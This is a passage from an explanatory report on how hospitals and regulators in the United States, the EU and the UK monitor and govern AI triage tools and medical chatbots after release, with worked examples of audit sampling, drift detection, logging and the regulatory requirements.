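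An audit that finds no missed emergencies can also be falsely reassuring. If doctors review 300 patients rated non-urgent and find no emergency, up to 1% of all patients with that rating could still be emergencies. In this department that would be nine a week, nearly half of all its emergencies.

The hospital should also link every patient's record to later admissions and deaths, including those at other hospitals. Linkage covers everyone, but it leaves out harm that did not lead to an admission and includes some admissions unrelated to the first visit. The hospital still needs a random sample of patients to estimate how many of the tool's misses the linkage leaves out, and the sample would quickly reveal a tool that was failing badly.

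Disagreement between models can help identify records to review. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes five independent models that check the output of a commercial brain-bleed detector without access to its internal workings. When the detector reported a bleed, warning radiologists about disagreement improved accuracy at every prevalence examined. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit. The same would happen in triage. In the invented department of 1,000 patients from the first section, a checker that wrongly flagged 5% of the 882 correctly cleared patients would raise 44 false alerts to find at most four emergencies.

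That trade-off is poor for a nurse in the middle of a shift but good for a doctor who reviews 48 records later in the week. The doctor should also review some of the other 838 patients and weight the results. If they review 50, each miss they find counts as about 17.

### Correcting for treatment

A useful tool can look inaccurate once staff act on its alerts. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) treats this as confounding by medical interventions.

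One partial solution is to monitor the patients the tool did not flag, since no alert prompted anyone to treat them. In the earlier example, the alerts halved deterioration among flagged patients, while the number of unflagged patients who deteriorated stayed at 18 of 900. Treatment prompted by alerts cannot explain a rise in that number, though a rise could still go unnoticed if some cases were never diagnosed.

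An analyst can use the flagged patients whom staff did not treat early to estimate what would have happened to the rest without early treatment. Each patient not treated early gets a weight of one divided by the chance that a similar patient is not treated early. In the table, 100 patients were flagged, and staff gave early treatment to 90% of the sicker ones and half of the others.

| Flagged patients | Not treated early | Deteriorated without treatment | Weight | Estimated deteriorations if nobody were treated |
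|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sicker patients | 6 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 40 less sick patients | 20 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| All 100 | 26 | 8 | | 40 |

The unweighted rate among untreated patients is 8 of 26, or 31%, which is too low because staff treated most of the sicker patients. Weighting corrects it to 40%, but the estimate for the sicker group depends on just six people. The method also fails if staff treated every patient of some kind, or if they acted on something nobody recorded, such as how grey a patient looked.

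Withholding a small random share of alerts would give a cleaner comparison. This is hard to justify for high-risk patients but easier to defend close to the alert threshold, where nobody knows whether an alert does more good than harm.

### Monitoring language models

The methods above are harder to apply to language models for three reasons. A hospital may not control which version of the model answers, the inputs are free text, and nobody holds a shared record of advice and outcomes for public chatbots.

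Rerunning a fixed set of test cases can show whether a model has changed. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford does this for automated tasks such as screening patients for transfer. Each task has a set of real records with clinician-checked answers, which the team reruns whenever a supplier updates or retires a model. The team also periodically re-extracts data for some of the same patients to detect faults in how records reach the model. A hospital whose supplier does not announce updates could run the cases every night, repeating each one several times to allow for random variation.

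Fixed cases cannot reveal a change in what people type. To detect one, an analyst can convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings from month to month as with any other input. The software library from Fernández-Narro and colleagues measures the distance between two batches on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (distributions that do not overlap).

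Someone also has to read a sample of the answers. Stanford lets clinicians chat with a model about a patient's record, and the team used an automated check to compare summaries from 10% of sessions with the record. The team estimated that each summary contained an average of 0.73 unsupported statements and 1.60 contradictions. Clinicians can also rate answers with a thumbs up or down, but such ratings would be a weak safeguard for public triage because a person who has been wrongly reassured has no reason to complain yet. A chatbot company could ask users a few days later what happened to them, or ask permission to link their conversations to medical records, but the people who fared worst would be the least likely to reply.

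### A global log for medical AI

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format, MedLog, for recording every use of a medical AI system. MedLog is based on syslog, the standard way computers record events. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, the intermediate steps, the output, the outcome, and any feedback. The system writes the first fields when someone calls the model and adds outcomes and feedback when they become known.

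The team tested MedLog in four places. One was an intensive-care unit in Bern, where clinicians had noticed that a model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure raised many alarms just after admission. The log covered 212 patients and showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. In that hour, patients who later deteriorated set off alarms about as often as those who stayed stable, so the team stopped sending doctors the first hour's alerts.

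The Bern log also showed that predicted risk was lower the longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody could have seen this fault at the bedside. In New York, a log of 2.9 million predictions about whether patients would keep their appointments showed that the model did worse during severe weather. The other pilots covered sepsis reporting in San Diego and 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City.

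None of the pilots involved sorting new arrivals by urgency, but a triage tool would benefit from the same record. A log of model versions would have shown whether OpenAI changed ChatGPT Health between the two rounds of the Mount Sinai test. The record is weakest on outcomes, because Noori and colleagues ask for them only when feasible and a log cannot show what later happened to someone who asked a chatbot about chest pain and closed the window.

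### Who acts, and on what trigger

Monitoring helps only if someone is responsible for acting on what it finds. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's rule that each monitoring plan must name the measures, when to review them, who acts on a change and what that person does. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organizations give each model three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that a separate team oversee the people who run the tool, with no members in common if possible.

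For a triage tool, the plan might look like this.

| Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An input stops arriving or changes units | Switch the tool off the same day | IT owner |
| The share of patients flagged leaves its normal range | Look for changes in software, patients or practice, and review a sample of records | Clinical lead and data scientist |
| The miss-rate chart reaches its limit, or the tool misses an emergency with serious harm | Pause the tool and investigate | Clinical lead, who informs the oversight team |
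| The supplier releases a new version | Run it silently beside the old one first | IT owner and data scientist |
| The investigation finds a lasting change in patients or practice | Reset the threshold or retrain, then repeat the silent trial | Oversight team |

A hospital can safely pause a tool only if staff can work without it. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to prepare a substitute workflow before release. In triage, the substitute would usually be the nurse's ordinary scale, and nurses who have relied on the tool for two years may need practice using the scale alone.

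Rolling back to the last version that worked fixes a bad update, but it doesn't help when the patients have changed, because the old version is just as out of date. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital may be unable to roll back unless its contract guarantees access to an old version.

Retraining is the slowest response and often the wrong one. The breast-screening system needed a new threshold for the new scanner software, and a broken data feed needs repair. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that a fall in performance does not by itself identify concept shift, because changes in the patients or in prevalence can also cause it. When retraining is right, a regulator may have to approve the plan for changing the model in advance.

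Staff reports can also trigger a review. Duke Health in North Carolina has added an AI flag to its ordinary patient-safety reports. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the investigation. This takes front-line staff little time, but it works only if they know that an AI tool was involved, and patients are even less likely than staff to know.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools

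The US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025) found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, 82% of those hospitals evaluated their tools for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored them after installation. These figures probably overstate monitoring, because the hospitals reported on themselves, a single check after installation may count, and fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models. About three-quarters said that several groups were accountable for evaluation, which can mean thorough oversight or that nobody in particular is responsible.

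Suppliers rarely seem to plan for monitoring after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for it.

Monitoring takes money and staff, and IHI judges that most health systems cannot yet afford to do it comprehensively. Joyce and colleagues point to a registry run by the American College of Radiology, which automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organizations and reports back to each one. A similar registry for triage could shorten the wait for enough cases. Ten departments that each see 20 emergencies a week would together reach 390 emergencies in two weeks, while one department alone would need 20 weeks. Pooling results would work well for detecting a fault in the shared software. If the tool had failed in only one department, results from the other nine would dilute the signal, and that department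 would still have to find the fault in its own records.

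## What regulators require

Hospitals and companies can adopt all of these checks voluntarily. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require some of them, but mainly for software that counts as a medical device. In all three, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do.

### United States: which triage tools are devices

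Under American law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on January 29, explains the four criteria that such software must meet to be excluded:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
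2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a single test result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Most triage tools fail at least one criterion.

| Tool | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|
| Software that looks for a stroke in a brain scan | 1, 2 and 3 |
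| An alarm that detects sepsis from the patient's record | 3 and 4 |
| An algorithm that says whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major center | 3 and 4 |
| An alert for deterioration, based on hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | All four |
| Software that gives recommendations to patients | 3 |

Urgency matters for the fourth criterion because a clinician in a hurry has little time to check the software's reasoning and is more prone to automation bias. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not define a time-critical decision. At a town hall in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that some software predicting harm within 24 hours may still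 meet the fourth criterion. The agency does not intend to enforce its rules against software that fails only the third criterion, if a single recommendation or risk score is clinically appropriate.

This leaves room for argument about hospital risk scores. Suppose a model uses routine vital signs to predict whether a patient will deteriorate over the next day. If it pages a nurse, it is probably a device. If it adds a score to the patient list and shows the basis for it, its maker could argue that the nurse has time to check. A shift in the patient population would make both versions equally less accurate, but the agency might not review the version that only displays a score.

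The fourth criterion does require some openness about training data. One of the FDA's examples is a mammography follow-up tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The tool remains a device partly because its maker does not say how the cases were distributed across sites, so a doctor cannot judge whether the results would apply to their own patients.

In the same month, the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products, which covers low-risk products that encourage healthy living. A triage tool would not fit this category easily. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* (2026), claims or functions that suggest clinical decisions or time-critical use can still bring a product under FDA oversight. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on January 7 the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Developers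 now have less official advice on what evidence to collect.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, which requires the maker to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed predecessor. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. If no suitable predecessor exists, the maker can request a De Novo classification. If the request is granted, makers of later devices can use that device as the predecessor.

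Equivalence to another product is a weak standard for a triage tool. A hospital needs to know whether the tool does better than the hospital's own nurses on its own patients, and equivalence doesn't show that.

The rules are stricter for software that reorders a radiologist's worklist. The federal regulation for this type of device, 21 CFR 892.2080, requires tests showing that the triage is effective. The test set must include enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by how the images were acquired, to estimate performance in each. The label must describe the patients and users covered and the situations in which the tool may fail. These rules nearly match three of the seven pre-release requirements, but they do not require a test at each hospital that buys the software.

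In October 2025, Harrison.ai sought to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage tools, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. A manufacturer that already had clearance for one product could have released new products of the same type without another review if it had a plan for monitoring them. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that entirely new products would skip review and that prospective trials in this field were still relatively scarce.

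On April 1, 2026, the FDA refused to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review, for reasons Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency had looked at every clearance over several years for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. It had put every application on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results, although many of the makers had earlier authorizations. It also rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong, since the true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has misled someone. This is good evidence for keeping the review, because the FDA found the problems before any hospital bought the products.

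### Changes and monitoring after clearance

A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get some changes authorized in advance (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

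A company might want to retrain a triage model every year and adjust its threshold at each hospital. Its plan could describe both changes and require each new version to catch at least as many emergencies as the old one in a reserved test set. If a version passes, the company can release it without another submission. Extending the tool to children, or giving it directly to patients, would probably require a new submission.

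This suits triage tools well because hospitals often need different thresholds. But a plan is optional, and it does not require the maker to look for distribution shifts. A company that never updates its model can comply fully even if the patient population changes.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life, gives the fullest advice on distribution shift. It recommends describing the training and test data, reporting results by subgroup, evaluating usability and planning to monitor performance. In its guidance plans for fiscal 2026, FDA put the final version on the lower-priority B-list. Like other FDA guidance, the final version would not be binding.

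In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in practice. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that the agency noted many such devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The request created no new duties (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The binding duties after release are mostly to report incidents. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These rules miss any harm that nobody connects with the software.

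### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use the kind of AI behind chatbots. The FDA states in it that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Even so, no other official American document comes as close to describing the tests that chatbot triage needs.

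The FDA's discussion paper proposes rating risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some of the FDA's examples, in which recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" to such advice does not make it less directive. The FDA's paper also treats needless escalation as harmful, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

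Testing would start with benchmarks of the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone". The benchmarks would cover missed and needless escalation, reworded messages, long conversations, and users with different dialects and levels of literacy. Results would then be confirmed in more realistic settings, for example through a silent trial (which the paper calls shadow deployment), conversations with trained actors or, for some devices, a prospective study. These proposals match much of the pre-release list. However, actors who know the whole case may be as unrealistically forthcoming as the simulated patients in the Oxford trial.

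The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of sampled outputs and checks for drift among the possible monitoring methods. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, supports this approach because a pre-release study tests one version at one time, while monitoring continues.

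Monitoring detects a failure only after patients have encountered it, and it is slow to detect missed emergencies. The FDA cited the limits of monitoring when it refused the radiology petition, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Relying on monitoring makes more sense for a tool whose outputs a clinician checks than for one that tells people to stay at home. A company offering the second kind of tool should at least have to show first that it has a low miss rate on clear emergencies.

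RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments arrived. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers held responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. This is reasonable for the model itself, but a developer cannot see whether one hospital's data feed has broken. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants the framework to exclude software that is not legally a device.

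### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent certifier called a notified body must assess the maker's evidence. The maker must also keep evaluating that evidence and collect data on the device throughout its life. Makers therefore have a firmer duty to monitor their devices in the EU than in the United States.

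The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI medical devices requiring assessment by a notified body. Several of its articles deal with out-of-distribution failure almost directly:

- Article 10 requires suitably representative data that take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system.
- Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are aware of automation bias.
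- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and safeguards against feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release.
- Article 26 makes the organizations that use a system, such as hospitals, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months.
- Article 72 makes the provider collect and analyze performance data for as long as the system is in use.

The Act sets no limit on how many emergencies a triage tool may miss. A provider must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions, but whether that accuracy is "appropriate" will depend on technical standards and the judgement of notified bodies. Much as under the FDA's change control plans, a system that keeps learning after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

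None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and on August 2, 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. A tool that sorts patients in an emergency department could fall into both groups. Annex III does not exclude medical devices, so the tool's maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The case for the later date is stronger for a scan-reading tool or a general symptom checker.

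Systems already on the market when the duties begin will mostly be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. This could discourage makers from updating old models that need it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where the high-risk duties would not apply directly. Supporters want to spare makers two overlapping sets of rules. But the device regulation has no equivalent of Article 10's detailed rules on training data, so those rules would need a replacement.

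### United Kingdom

Britain's medical device regulations date from 2002 and are based on older EU law. They put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class, where the maker declares that its own product complies. Since June 2025, amendments have given makers in Great Britain stricter duties to monitor devices on the market and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

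The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been using a programme called the AI Airlock to work out what further regulation AI needs. Companies test their products with the MHRA and the National Health Service (NHS) to find where the existing rules fail. One of the first companies to take part was Newton's Tree, whose product monitors other AI tools in hospitals for signs of drift. Participation is voluntary and does not mean a product is approved.

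In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission can only advise, so any new legal duties would have to come from ministers and Parliament.

The strongest British requirements for triage tools come from two NHS standards that long predate chatbots. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that deploy them. Both are mandatory in England under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The deploying organization must keep the safety case up to date as the system or its use changes.

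These standards can cover software that is not a medical device, and they require the hospital to consider its own conditions as well as the supplier's evidence. An NHS hospital installing a sepsis alarm should therefore ask what happens if blood results arrive late or staff silence the alerts. But the standards were written for health IT in general and do not require a silent trial, a minimum number of emergencies or a test for shortcuts, so a hospital could complete the required documents with little evidence about the model.

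### Consumer chatbots

A general chatbot usually falls outside medical device law because its maker does not present it as a medical product. The EU regulation defines intended purpose by what the maker says in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The MHRA similarly said in 2023 that general-purpose language models were unlikely to be devices if their developers made no medical claims. A model that a developer adapts for a medical purpose would probably be a device. A disclaimer does not exempt a product if the rest of its marketing implies a medical use.

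American law gives the regulator more latitude, because the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from the maker's words. Its January guidance also states that software giving recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. However, that guidance focuses on tools for professionals and refers readers to older policies for other software. One of those policies, on mobile apps and other device software, says the agency does not intend to enforce its requirements on symptom questionnaires that recommend a suitable type of health facility. A chatbot that asks about chest pain and suggests an emergency department does something similar, but is much less predictable.

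OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Regulators have good reasons to give such statements some weight. A chatbot can answer questions about anything, and no company could prove in advance that every answer is safe. If actual use alone decided what counts as a medical device, search engines and medical encyclopedias might qualify too. Strict rules could also lead companies to block health questions, which would leave some people with worse information or none.

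A company that knows millions of people ask its product about symptoms can foresee the harm, whatever its terms of use say. When regulators rely on a product's stated purpose, they also reward the wrong behaviour. A company that builds and tests a narrow triage tool takes on the duties of a device maker, while one that offers the same advice through a general chatbot may avoid them. A person using that chatbot at home then gets less protection than a nurse using a regulated alarm, even though the person has no clinician to catch a mistake.

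So far, little generative AI has been through device review. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it "in a regulated way". Innolitics cites the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, which it describes as a conversational front end to a fixed protocol. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative AI device.

The best solution is probably to regulate the triage function rather than the general model. American law already allows this, since one product can contain both device and non-device functions, and the FDA acknowledged in its summary of a 2024 advisory meeting that foundation models may not themselves be devices. If a company invites users to enter symptoms or connect medical records, and its product then gives advice on how soon to seek care, that function should meet the standards for a triage tool. An ordinary chatbot that receives an unexpected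 question about chest pain is a harder case. Requiring the company only to test the chatbot's advice on clear emergencies and publish the results would be easier to justify than full device review.

### Requirements compared

Every row of the table except the last covers triage tools that count as medical devices. "AI Act" marks duties that start in December 2027 or August 2028, and "NHS" marks duties under the two English standards.

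| Requirement | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement of intended patients and users | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Limit on under-triage, set against current practice | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tests of foreseeable shifts and wording | Advisory | Binding (AI Act), in general terms | Advisory |
| Results by subgroup | Binding for radiology triage, otherwise advisory | Binding where appropriate (AI Act) | Advisory |
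| Safety case | Absent | Absent | Binding (NHS) |
| Silent trial and local threshold at each site | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Study with real users | Advisory for most tools | Depends on the tool and its evidence | Depends on the tool and its evidence |
| Staged release with stopping rules | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Performance monitoring by the maker | Mostly advisory; incident reports binding | Binding | Binding |
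| Monitoring by the hospital | Mostly absent; incident reports binding | Binding (AI Act) | Binding (NHS) |
| Control of significant changes to the model | Binding; advance plan optional | Binding | Binding |
| Triage tests for a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose | Absent | Absent | Absent |
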